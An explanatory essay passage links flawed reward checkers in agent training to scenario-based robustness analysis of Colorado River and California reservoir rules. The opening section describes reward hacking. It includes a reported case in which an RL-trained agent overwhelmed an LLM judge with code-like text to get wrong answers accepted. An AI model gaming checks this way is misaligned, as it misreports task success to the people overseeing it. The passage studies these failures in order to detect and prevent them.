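If the checker's errors are random, they mainly slow learning down. Suppose the checker accepts a share f of wrong solutions and rejects a share m of correct ones. A correct solution then earns an average reward of 1 − m and a wrong one earns f, so the difference is 1 − f − m, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. With f at 0.1 and m at 0.2, the difference is 0.7, which is a weaker signal but still favours correct solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) derives the same factor for GRPO and points out that an agent can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

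SynthAPI's filter can miss systematic errors because it tests each checker on the untouched database and on one correct solution, but never on a wrong one. For example, the checker for "buy a red mug" might test only whether the user has a new order. It would fail the untouched database and pass the reference solution, so the task would survive the filter, but an agent that bought a blue mug would also pass.

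In imitation learning, a checker like this does limited harm. GLM-5.2 was trying to follow the instruction and got no reward from the checker, so the only wrong examples in the training data would be its occasional mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives the same reward for any mug, so it may learn to ignore the colour if the first mug in the catalogue takes fewer steps to find. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls a wrong result that passes the checker a silent false positive, and describes these errors as more dangerous than false negatives because they are more directly connected to reward hacking, in which an agent learns to earn reward without doing the task.

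*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, reports that an agent trained by reinforcement learning in simulated apps learned to exploit the language model that judged part of its results. In some search tasks, a correct attempt makes only one change to the apps' data. The agent learned to fill that one action with increasingly complex code-like text, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The researchers added a check on the style of the agent's output, which stopped the behaviour in later experiments.

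They also describe a way to find such faults before training. They alter a reference solution in ways that should or should not matter, and see whether the checker responds correctly to each version. For the red mug, one altered solution would buy a blue mug, which the checker should reject. Another would look at the catalogue twice before buying the red one, which the checker should accept. This method only finds errors that someone thought to test for, whereas an agent in training may try thousands of other things.

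A stricter check can also cause problems. Xu and colleagues combined two tests, one comparing the final database with that of a reference solution and the other comparing the agent's tool calls with the reference calls. Weighting the tests equally gave the best BFCL score, 41.4%, and using either test alone gave worse results. Matching the calls too closely penalises good solutions, because different sequences of calls can be equally correct. The final database, however, doesn't record everything the agent should have done.

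Faulty environments can produce the opposite error, in which the agent fails through no fault of its own. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks on training websites written by language models could be completed within the allowed number of steps. Agents trained on these sites learned poorly because many of their failures came from broken pages. Agents trained on more thoroughly verified sites did better on held-out sites. SynthAPI's reference solutions should catch most tasks that can't be completed. Zeng and colleagues tried having language models write their environments and checkers, but found it too hard to maintain quality without human work, so they wrote all 400 by hand.

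Choosing tasks with a success rate near one half helps exclude those with the worst faults, such as broken tasks that always fail and tasks whose checkers accept everything. It does not exclude tasks with a loophole that the agent finds in about half its attempts. These tasks have the highest possible learnability, so the agent would practise them often, and each update would make it more likely to use the loophole. Under a rule like RLVE's, the rising success rate would then count as progress, and the agent would move on to harder tasks.

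## The Colorado River plan, a scenario analysis of 1,200 futures

In 2026 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the large federal dams in the western states, compared new rules for the two main reservoirs on the Colorado River. It used scenario analysis, in which planners simulate a plan under many possible futures.

### From written scenarios to robust decision making

The first scenarios were stories about how a nuclear war might begin. Herman Kahn and other analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, wrote them in the 1950s so that military planners would consider possibilities they might otherwise dismiss. The oil company Shell took up the practice around 1970. Its planners, led by Pierre Wack, wrote a few contrasting stories about the oil market. In one, the producing countries forced up the price, so Shell's managers had already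 thought about such a shock when it came in 1973.

A few stories can't show how a plan would perform in all the futures between them, and their writers may miss the future that matters. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND used large numbers of computer simulations instead. Their method, robust decision making, has four steps:

1. People propose one or more plans.
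2. A computer simulates every plan in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. An algorithm looks for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. People revise the plans to cope with those conditions and run the simulations again.

The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if it may not be the best plan for the most likely one. Lempert and his colleagues intended the method for cases of deep uncertainty, where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely each future is, or how to value the outcomes.

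The main difficulty in planning for the Colorado is that scientists don't agree on how to assign probabilities to its future flow, though they expect it to shrink. The choice of historical period alone makes a large difference. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the river's natural flow averaged 14.6 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2024, but 13.0 million if the average starts in 1988 and 12.4 million if it starts in 2000. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot, and is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Natural flow is an estimate of what would pass Lees Ferry, just below Lake Powell, if nobody dammed or diverted the river.

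Calculating the risk of an empty reservoir from the long record gives a much lower figure than using the recent record. The Bureau now believes that its earlier risk projections understated the danger and contributed to weak protection against the drought. It began working with RAND on an alternative to such projections during a 2012 study of the river's supply and demand.

### Five plans for two reservoirs

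The Colorado supplies about 40 million people and 5.5 million acres of farmland. Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, releases water through the Grand Canyon to Lake Mead, behind Hoover Dam. Lake Mead in turn supplies Arizona, California, Nevada and Mexico. The rules for running the two reservoirs date from 2007 and expire in 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), released in January, compares five plans to replace them:

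- **No Action**, which the law requires as a baseline, broadly returns to the practice before 2007.
- **Basic Coordination** is the Bureau's own design and needs no new agreement among water users.
- **Enhanced Coordination** draws on ideas from Native American tribes and federal agencies.
- **Maximum Operational Flexibility** builds on a proposal from conservation groups.
- **Supply Driven** combines ideas from the seven states that share the river.

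Each plan is a rule that turns observations, such as reservoir levels and recent flows, into decisions about how much water to release from Lake Powell and how much to cut deliveries to users below Lake Mead. Under Supply Driven, for example, Lake Powell's annual release is mainly 65% of the three-year average natural flow, so an average of 12 maf gives a release of 7.8 maf. Cuts to deliveries start when Lake Mead falls to 1,145 feet above sea level and reach 2.1 maf a year at 1,000 feet. The three states normally receive 7.5 maf a year.

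### Choosing the futures

A streamflow trace is one possible sequence of river flows from 2027 to 2060. The Bureau took 400 traces from five collections.

| Collection | Traces used | How researchers made them |
|---|---|---|
| Recent record | 36 | Replayed the flows of 1988–2023 from different starting years |
| Climate projections | 64 | Fed climate-model output into a model of rainfall and runoff |
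| Drying with variability | 100 | Resampled past flows, then added a decline from warming and larger swings |
| Sixteenth-century drought | 50 of 100 | Shuffled the flows of 1576–1600, reconstructed from tree rings |
| Older climate projections | 150 of 5,600 | Put projected flows into wet and dry spells like those in the tree-ring record |

*The 400 streamflow traces, from the Bureau of Reclamation.*

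The Bureau used every trace in the first three collections. It selected traces from the other two with the Kennard-Stone algorithm, which repeatedly adds the trace that differs most from those already in the set. The algorithm measures difference using 13 statistics, including the driest single year, the wettest five years and the long-term average. Selecting traces this way helps fill the gaps that can remain inside a wide range.

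In the draft, the Bureau combined each trace with three starting reservoir levels, which gave 1,200 futures. It simulated every plan in all of them. Other models then used the results to estimate effects on electricity, fish, air quality and more.

### Finding where a plan fails

The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) (the initials stand for decision making under deep uncertainty) explains how the Bureau scored the plans. It first set goals for each thing people care about. One goal is that Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet in every month. This leaves a margin of 10 feet above the level at which Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity and may become unreliable at releasing water. A plan's robustness is the share of futures in which it meets the goal:

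robustness = (number of futures that meet the goal) / (number of futures).

The score doesn't reveal what goes wrong in the other futures. For that, the Bureau used the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that looks for a simple rule separating successes from failures. The Bureau's version has two steps:

1. For each of 15 flow statistics, the program finds a cut-off. At least 90% of the futures on the favourable side must meet the goal, and the program picks the cut-off that brings this share closest to 90%.
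2. It keeps the statistic that best predicts failure, on average across the plans.

Suppose 500 futures have no ten-year drought drier than 12.5 maf a year, and a plan meets its goal in 470 of them, or 94%. Lowering the cut-off to 11.9 maf adds 100 drier futures, and the plan meets its goal in 70 of those. That makes 540 of 600, or exactly 90%, so the cut-off is 11.9 maf.

The Bureau found the same figure for the Supply Driven plan. Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averages less than 11.9 maf a year over ten years. The driest ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 maf. The plan will therefore probably fail to meet this goal unless the river becomes wetter than it has been recently.

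The result is useful because people can decide whether a plan should survive a repeat of a past drought even if they disagree about how likely such a drought is. But the rule is approximate, since the plan fails in about a tenth of the futures on the favourable side. PRIM can combine several statistics, but the Bureau used one at a time to keep the results easy to understand. All 15 statistics describe river flow, so the rule can't identify a failure that requires both a moderate drought and a low reservoir at the start.

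### The final statement and the decision

The draft named no preferred plan because the Bureau of Reclamation still hoped the seven states would agree on one. They did not, and the Bureau's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), published in July, added the Bureau's own preferred plan. The final statement's main analysis used 400 futures instead of 1,200, presumably with a single set of starting levels.

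| Plan | Largest yearly cut (maf) | Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Lake Mead stays above 975 feet | Flow threshold for Lake Powell (maf a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven, cuts by seniority | 2.1 | 35% | 69% | 12.5 |
| Supply Driven, cuts in proportion | 2.1 | 35% | 81% | 12.5 |
| Preferred | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
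| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

*Percentages are shares of futures that meet the goal throughout 2027–2039. The last column gives the average flow in 2027–2036 at or below which Lake Powell is likely to drop below 3,500 feet at least once. Cuts include assumed reductions to Mexico. From the Bureau of Reclamation.*

The preferred plan is far from the most robust at Lake Powell. Maximum Operational Flexibility meets the goal there in 94% of futures, but it can cut deliveries by up to 4.0 maf a year. The Bureau argues that its preferred plan strikes a better balance. If the next decade is about as dry as the driest on record, the plan protects both reservoirs about as well as the most protective alternatives do, with average cuts close to those under the Supply Driven alternative.

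Its protection weakens in more extreme droughts. In futures where flow averages less than 10 maf a year over the decade, it keeps Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in 62% of months, compared with 87% for Maximum Operational Flexibility. No plan performs well in these futures. Even under the three most protective plans, Lake Mead is below 975 feet in about half the months or more.

The flow thresholds in the final statement can't be compared directly with the draft's 11.9 maf, because they refer to average flow over one particular decade, while the draft's figure referred to the worst drought in the whole simulation. Supply Driven's threshold is now 12.5 maf. Nine of the 111 ten-year periods since 1906 were that dry, and seven of those nine ended in 2000 or later. No ten-year period has been as dry as the preferred plan's threshold of 10.1 maf. But the Bureau expects 2017–2026 to be the driest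 yet, at about 11.5 maf, so past extremes are an uncertain guide to future ones.

The threshold is also not a safe limit, because the preferred plan can fail when flows stay above it. Under that plan, Lake Powell falls below 3,500 feet by 2039 in 42% of futures. Only a little over a quarter of the traces described in the draft average less than 12.4 maf a year, so far fewer than 42% can average less than the threshold of 10.1 maf. The plan must therefore fail in many wetter futures. Some of these failures may occur in the three years after the decade that the threshold covers. Others probably result from the order of the years, since a few dry years at the start can drain a low reservoir even if the decade as a whole is not exceptional. Thresholds can also mislead when used to compare plans. Basic Coordination meets the goal in fewer futures than Supply Driven, even though its lower threshold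 makes it look safer.

The government adopted the preferred plan's framework on August 21, 2026, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*. The framework lasts ten years and sets limits rather than exact rules. For example, Lake Powell's annual release must normally be between 5.0 and 12.0 maf, and cuts to the three states can reach 3.0 maf. Within these limits, the Bureau will write new operating rules about every two years, giving priority to any agreement among the states. The Bureau's *Description of Alternatives* (2026) explains that it first intended to fix the rules for about 20 years, but decided this was unwise without an agreement and with the river's future so uncertain.

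To simulate the preferred plan, the Bureau had to pick one specific set of rules from the many that the framework allows. The plan's percentages therefore describe only that set, and the rules the Bureau actually adopts may do better or worse. The simulation also couldn't include the human judgement that will go into each revision.

The first set of rules covers 2027 and 2028 and aims to keep Lake Powell above 3,510 feet, according to KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan*. At the end of September 2026 the lake stood at 3,518 feet, only 8 feet above that target (Trapnell, 2026, *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record*). The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports that the two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake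 Powell began to fill in 1963.

### The study and simulation training, term by term

| Simulation training | Colorado River study |
|---|---|
| Environment | The Bureau's computer model of the river and its reservoirs |
| Level | A future: one streamflow trace with one set of starting levels |
| Policy | An operating plan |
| Return on a level | Whether the plan meets a goal in that future |
| Average return, or largest regret | Share of futures that meet the goal |
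| Teacher that finds hard levels | PRIM, which finds the conditions for failure |
| Update to the policy | People revise the plan |

An operating plan has to be short enough for states to negotiate over and courts to interpret, whereas a neural network's policy is spread over thousands or millions of numbers that nobody chose individually. The plan's shortness also limits overfitting, because a few thresholds can't memorise hundreds of traces as a network can memorise mazes.

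People revised the river plans over two and a half years of meetings, whereas a learning algorithm may adjust its policy thousands of times in a day. The Bureau also ran a public website where anyone could design a plan, simulate it in thousands of futures and see where it failed. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 plans, and the number of plans later passed 500. These experiments strongly influenced the rules in Maximum Operational Flexibility.

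The Environmental Defense Fund's *Conservation Groups' Joint Comment Letter* urged the Bureau to build a new plan from the elements that had worked in the analysis, rather than choose one of the draft's plans. This is close to the fourth step of robust decision making. The preferred plan does combine ideas from several proposals, although the Bureau also had to consider the law, tribal water rights and the chance of a later agreement, none of which a simulator can score.

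**Share of goals met and regret.** The Bureau's robustness score is an average return in which success counts as 1, failure counts as 0 and every future has the same weight. It is therefore closer to the objective of domain randomisation than to minimax regret. A future in which every plan fails lowers all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Futures in which no plan could succeed also add nothing to regret, but the Bureau would have needed to know the best achievable result in each future to calculate regret.

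Counting successes ignores how badly a plan fails. A plan that lets Lake Powell drop to 3,499 feet for one month gets the same zero as a plan that nearly empties it. The Bureau partly makes up for this by using many goals, with more than 100 separate analyses in the draft.

PRIM describes the failures in terms that people can check against the historical record, such as a ten-year drought drier than 11.9 maf. The teacher in maze training chooses what to simulate next, which PRIM does not do, but a buffer of hard mazes contains no such description. The test that reran agents on their worst 1% of levels, for instance, measured how badly they failed without identifying what those levels had in common.

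The study therefore explains each plan's weaknesses as well as ranking the plans. The explanation can help people choose a plan even if they disagree about future weather. It can't settle who should bear the cuts, which much of the negotiation between the states was about.

### Objections to the choice of futures

The Bureau assigns no probabilities to its futures and uses the robustness scores to rank plans, not as forecasts. But a score that counts every future equally depends on which futures are in the set. Suppose plan A meets a goal in 80% of dry futures and 80% of wet ones, while plan B meets it in 60% of dry futures and 95% of wet ones. If three quarters of the futures are dry, A scores 80% and B about 69%. If one quarter are dry, B scores about 86% and ranks above A.

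Changing the mix of futures would be unlikely to reverse the widest gaps in the final results, such as 94% against 19% at Lake Powell. But at Lake Mead, three of the plans score 72%, 74% and 77%. The first two differ by about eight futures out of 400, so a modest change to the mix could reverse their order.

Critics could fault the set as too dry or too wet. At least half of the traces contain a ten-year drought worse than any since 1906, while no more than about a quarter contain a decade wetter than any on record. But almost three quarters have a higher average flow than the river has had since 2000, so someone who expects the recent drought to continue would find the scores too optimistic. The Kennard-Stone algorithm is also designed to pick unusual traces, which is a good way to find weaknesses but makes the share of successes harder to interpret.

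The Bureau also removed 996 very wet traces, about 18% of the older climate projections, before selecting from the rest. It considered their high flows dubious and did not want them to shift the whole set. It did not apply the same filter to the newer climate projections, which supply most of the wettest single years in the final set. The filter makes little difference to a test of drought protection, but it leaves fewer futures for testing how the plans handle floods.

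The Bureau partly answers these objections in the final statement by reporting some results separately for four ranges of average flow, from 12–13 maf a year down to less than 10. Readers who expect flows near the recent average can look at only the first range, so the proportions of the full set matter less to them. Separate ranges don't help with conditions that are the same in every future. The Bureau lists population growth and changes in water use among the uncertainties facing the river, but its futures differ only in streamflow and, in the draft, starting levels. PRIM therefore could not have revealed that a plan fails if demand grows faster than expected.

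## California reservoir rules trained on climate scenarios

People wrote the Colorado River plans and used simulations only to test them. A computer can also search for the rules, by simulating thousands of candidates and keeping those that do best across a set of futures. Water researchers call this policy search. It makes planning much more like training an agent, and it raises the same question of whether the rules will work in futures outside the training set.

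*How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness* (Cohen, Zeff and Herman, 2021) studies this question with a model of three reservoirs in northern California: Shasta, Oroville and Folsom. Together they hold about 9 million acre-feet, storing water from winter storms and spring snowmelt for farms and cities to use in the dry summer. Their operators have to leave space for floods in winter and still fill the reservoirs before summer. A warmer climate makes this harder because the snow melts earlier, when the existing rules may still require empty space.

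### Thirty-four settings

The team kept the form of the existing rules and let an algorithm change 34 settings:

- One sets how cautiously operators forecast the year's runoff, which determines whether they treat the year as wet, critically dry or one of three types in between.
- Fifteen set how cautiously they forecast the inflow still to come, with one setting for each reservoir in each type of year.
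- Fifteen limit how far each reservoir may cut its releases to save water, again for each type of year.
- Three set how many days earlier than now each reservoir may start to refill after the flood season.

Each setting has 60 possible values, which gives about 10⁶⁰ combinations. The team searched them with an evolutionary algorithm, which simulates a group of candidates, keeps the better ones, and mixes and alters their settings to make the next group. Each search on a training set tested up to 50,000 candidates. The algorithm uses only a candidate's total scores, whereas reinforcement learning can identify which actions led to reward.

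Five scores measure flood control, water left in the reservoirs at the end of September, flow through the river delta, water pumped to the south, and electricity. The algorithm maximises the average of each score over the training futures, as domain randomisation does with an agent's return. Because the goals conflict, the search produces a set of candidates, each of which beats every other candidate on at least one goal, though not necessarily the same goal each time.

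For its future scenarios, the team used the years 2070 to 2100 from 97 projections by 31 climate models. By the end of the century, average river flow ranges across the projections from about half to one and a half times its historical level. Snowpack shrinks in every projection.

### Baseline regret

The team also ran a separate search for each future, tuning the 34 settings to that future alone. The resulting rules show what operators could achieve if they knew the whole future in advance but had to use rules of the same form. Baseline regret measures how much worse the existing rules perform than these tuned rules.

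With a single goal, baseline regret would be a simple subtraction, but the team had several, so they measured the volume between the existing rules and the tuned ones. Suppose there are only two goals. One set of tuned rules improves water supply by 0.8 and flood control by 0.3, and another improves them by 0.4 and 0.6. Each set covers a rectangle with an area of 0.24, and the rectangles overlap by 0.12, so the baseline regret is their combined area, 0.36.

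A future has low baseline regret if the existing rules already handle it well or if no setting would help much. A drought too severe for any setting to make much difference therefore scores low, for the same reason that an unsolvable maze does.

The team scored the trained rules in each test future by the share of this volume that they recovered:

robustness = volume between trained and existing rules / baseline regret.

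If the trained rules in the example improve water supply by 0.5 and flood control by 0.3, they cover an area of 0.15 and score 0.15/0.36, or about 0.42. A score of 1 would mean they performed as well as rules tuned to that future. With five goals, rules that achieved 80% of the possible improvement in each would score only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

### Seven training sets and four test sets

A clustering algorithm sorted the futures into three groups by streamflow, snowpack and baseline regret. The 25 high-regret futures included both wet and dry ones. The low-regret futures formed a wetter group of 33 and a drier group of 39.

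The team randomly split each group roughly in half for training and testing. It trained rules on each group's training futures alone (13 high-regret, 17 wet and 20 dry), on each pair of groups, and on all 50 training futures. It then tested the rules on each group's test futures and on all 47 test futures together.

The team compared pairs of training sets using a one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group of scores tends to be higher than another. They counted a difference as significant at p ≤ 0.05.

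| Test futures | Best training set | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| High-regret (12) | High-regret (13) and all (50), not significantly different | |
| Low-regret wet (16) | High-regret plus wet (30), ahead of every other set | High-regret alone beat wet plus dry (37) |
| Low-regret dry (19) | High-regret plus dry (33) | Wet alone and high-regret plus wet ranked lowest |
| All (47) | No clear winner | High-regret alone and all 50 each beat wet, dry, and wet plus dry |

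*Results from Cohen and colleagues, with the number of futures in brackets.*

Each test set allows 42 one-sided comparisons, so about two would appear significant by chance even if all seven training sets were equally good. A single significant result is therefore weak evidence, but the best training set in each of the three separate groups includes the high-regret futures.

Rules trained on the 13 high-regret futures performed better than rules trained on the 37 low-regret ones, even though the two sets cover similar ranges of streamflow and snowpack. This was true even on the low-regret wet futures, where the rules trained on the larger set had the advantage of training on similar futures. The rules trained on the 13 futures also did no worse overall than rules trained on all 50.

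It is less certain that high regret was the reason. The study didn't include a training set of 13 futures drawn at random from the whole collection, so it doesn't show how well any small, mixed set would have done. Searches over more futures also took longer to settle, but every search had the same limit of 50,000 candidates, so the search over 37 futures may have been further from finished than the search over 13.

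Diversity is another possible explanation. The high-regret set scored 0.241 on the team's measure of diversity, compared with 0.197 for the 37 low-regret futures. But the measure includes differences in baseline regret as well as in streamflow and snowpack, and a few futures with very high regret account for much of the gap. Cohen and colleagues therefore doubt that diversity alone explains the result.

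The test was somewhat generous. Before scoring, the team kept only candidates that improved on the existing rules in every test future. Planners could not do this, because they would not know in advance which candidates would fail. The training and test futures are also related, since the 97 projections come from only 31 climate models.

Training on the high-regret futures took 6,500 hours of computing, and finding them took another 3,233. Training on the full set took 24,500 hours, about two and a half times the combined total. The saving depends on tuning rules to a single future taking little computing, and here each of those searches needed only 10,000 candidates.

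### What the trained rules do

Under the existing rules, the reservoirs lose much of the early snowmelt and are low during the irrigation season, even in wetter years. The trained rules hold back more water early in the season to leave more for later, a practice called hedging. Cohen and colleagues examined one compromise candidate from each of four training sets and found hedging in all four.

The candidate trained on high-regret and wet futures lets all three reservoirs start refilling at least 10 days earlier. In wetter years, it also uses very cautious forecasts at Shasta and Oroville, so operators release less in case the inflow turns out to be low. It keeps less water in the reservoirs than the existing rules do during the flood season but more in early summer, which explains how it can improve both flood control and water storage.

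The candidate trained on high-regret and dry futures makes deeper cuts in dry and critically dry years. The candidates trained on the 13 high-regret futures and on the 37 low-regret futures also hedge, but they leave less water at the end of the season and often have periods when little water goes south. Training on high-regret futures was therefore not necessary for discovering hedging, but the choice of training set affected how well the rules hedged.

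### A fixed selection instead of a curriculum

Regret-based level replay in the mazes also favoured levels where the policy fell short, but it updated its scores as the agent learned. Cohen and colleagues measured regret once, for the existing rules, and never changed the training set, so their method selects levels but does not provide a curriculum.

The search would keep simulating all 13 futures with equal weight even if it found almost at once that refilling earlier solved most of the problems in six of them. A replay method would turn to other futures in that case. The training set also stays fixed, so a future that the old rules handled well is never added, even if the new rules begin to fail in it. A planner could measure regret again for the new rules and select a new set, much like the last step of robust decision making, but the study selected futures only once.

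The selection also depends on the starting point. If California already had rules that refilled earlier, different futures would have high baseline regret.

The study could calculate regret much more directly than the maze methods could. Tuning the rules to one future took about 33 hours of computing, which is practical for 97 futures but not for millions of mazes. The evolutionary search may not have found the best settings, but its estimate of what was achievable did not depend on a learning agent's own predictions.

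### Overfitting to the record

Most reservoir rules come from historical records, which contain few severe floods or droughts. *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross-Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting* (Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider, 2020) describes how policy search can overfit to these records, especially to the order in which floods and droughts occurred. For example, a rule may perform well on the record only because a wet year followed a particular drought.

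Researchers tried two remedies from machine learning on Folsom Reservoir. Bagging creates many artificial records by resampling past flows, trains a policy on each and combines the policies. Cross-validation chooses among policies by testing them on data kept out of training. Some combinations of the two improved both water supply and flood control on new flow sequences, without extra computing.

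Even simple rules can overfit. In *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) trained rules for 14 California reservoirs on data from 2013 to 2023, with only three settings per reservoir and forecasts up to 14 days ahead. The rules raised average storage by 8.1% of capacity compared with a model of current operations, and never exceeded the maximum safe release during the training period.

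The team then repeated the training ten times, leaving out a different year each time and testing the rules on that year. Average storage changed by less than 2% at all but one reservoir. But three reservoirs exceeded their safe limits, on 20 days in total, and 19 of those days were in 2017, the year of the largest flood in the Oroville data. Rules trained without 2017 let some reservoirs stay too full to handle several floods in quick succession.

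Average storage alone would not have revealed this problem. To prevent it, the team lowered the maximum storage that the search could allow, based on how much smaller the largest flood in training was than the largest between 1994 and 2013. The record from those years had no forecasts to train on, but it still showed how large a flood could be. With the lower maximum, no reservoir exceeded its limit in the left-out years, and average storage fell by only 4%.

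Having few settings, as the Colorado plans do, therefore protects much less against overfitting when the training data contain only one or two large floods.

### Selected and random futures

*Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018) includes a comparison with random selection, which the California study lacks. It uses the lake problem, in which a hypothetical town decides how much phosphorus to release into a lake each year. Polluting the lake brings economic benefits, but beyond a threshold the damage can be irreversible.

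They chose their training futures in three steps:

1. They simulated five random plans in 500 futures each.
2. Of the 2,500 results, they kept the 206 that were worse than the median on all four of the town's goals.
3. They tried every possible group of four, about 72 million in all, and picked the group whose results differed most from one another.

Eker and Kwakkel then searched for good plans under each of the four futures separately, and tested the plans in 1,000 futures. Many of these plans were more robust than those designed for a single standard future, except in limiting the lake's maximum pollution. But the results were about as good when they used four random futures, which suggests that in this problem using several futures mattered more than choosing them carefully.

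That makes it more important for the California study to include a comparison with randomly selected futures, but it doesn't refute the case for selecting by regret. Eker and Kwakkel selected futures with bad and varied outcomes, and an outcome can be bad whatever plan is used. Their plans were also fixed schedules that could not respond to the lake's condition, whereas California's rules respond to storage, snow and forecasts.

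### Scores and rankings

The choice of futures also affects how planners compare existing plans. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) tested 4,611 plans for the lake problem on 300 sets of 20 to 100 futures. Some sets covered the possible conditions evenly, some clustered around four distinct futures, and some ran from the most favourable conditions to the least. It scored the plans with 11 measures of robustness, such as average performance, worst performance and largest regret.

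Changing the type of set often changed a plan's score by more than 10%, but it usually had little effect on the ranking. The team measured agreement between rankings with a version of Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of plans:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

For example, ten plans make 45 pairs. If 42 pairs are ranked in the same order under two sets of futures and three are ranked in the opposite order, τ is (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87. The main exceptions were measures based on the spread or shape of the results, which could rank the plans quite differently from one set of futures to another.

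In California, however, the ranking changed sharply between wet and dry test futures. Training on high-regret and wet futures gave the best rules for the wet test futures but some of the worst for the dry ones. The two findings are compatible because McPhail and colleagues spread their scenario sets over the same overall ranges, while Cohen and colleagues tested separately on wetter and drier climates. McPhail and colleagues also cite an airport planning study in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand but lost over a wide range.

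The lake study also took all its plans from searches under one standard future. It shows that planners can often rank a given list of plans reliably with different test sets, but it provides little evidence about training, where the choice of futures determines which plans are on the list.

### Optimising a robustness score

*Solving the robustness puzzle* (Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, 2025) examined how the choice of futures interacts with the search method and the measure of robustness. The study used neural networks to set water releases for a proposed dam in northern Australia and for Lake Como in Italy. One search method optimised a policy for each future separately and then picked the most robust policy, while the other directly optimised a robustness score over all the futures.

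The two methods gave similar results when the futures differed little, as in projections for the 2030s. With the more varied projections for the 2080s, direct optimisation usually produced more consistent performance. At Lake Como, it made the rules more robust against floods and very low water levels, but less robust in supplying downstream users.

The choice of measure could also lead to a bad policy. One measure, called undesirable deviations, adds up a policy's shortfalls in the futures where it does worse than its own median. A policy can therefore get a perfect score by performing equally badly in every future. When the team optimised this measure directly for the Australian dam, the resulting policy failed to meet demand almost all the time. The first method avoided this because it only considered policies that had already done well in at least one future. The failure resembles that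 of the software agents that exploited a faulty checker.

Huang and colleagues cite the California study as a warning that a few extreme futures can skew the search towards costly or risky rules. Its main result suggests otherwise, since training only on futures with high baseline regret, where better rules would help a lot, did no worse overall than training on all of them. But these futures need not be extremely wet or dry, so the study doesn't show that adding the most extreme futures would be safe. Huang and colleagues' results don't settle the question either, because they evaluated their policies on the same futures they had optimised them on.

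### Reinforcement learning in unfamiliar conditions

Researchers have also begun to test reinforcement learning on floods and climates that differ from those in training. According to an abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, one study trained an agent on artificially varied inflows to operate the gates of the Coralville Reservoir in Iowa, then tested it on the 2013 flood, which had a different pattern. The agent transferred well, and with some further training it nearly matched a policy optimised for that flood. A single flood is a much narrower test than the 47 futures in California, each of which covered three decades.

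Another study comes closer to testing a policy under the wrong climate. It used reinforcement learning to decide when to raise sea walls and when to combine them with other measures, such as moving people away from the coast. According to PreventionWeb, the learned strategies reduced expected net costs by 6–36% under moderate emissions and by up to 77% under high emissions, compared with other planning methods. Their regret was also lower when the climate departed from the projections. Some of this advantage may come from adjusting the defences as the sea rises, which a plan fixed in advance cannot do, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of training futures contributed.
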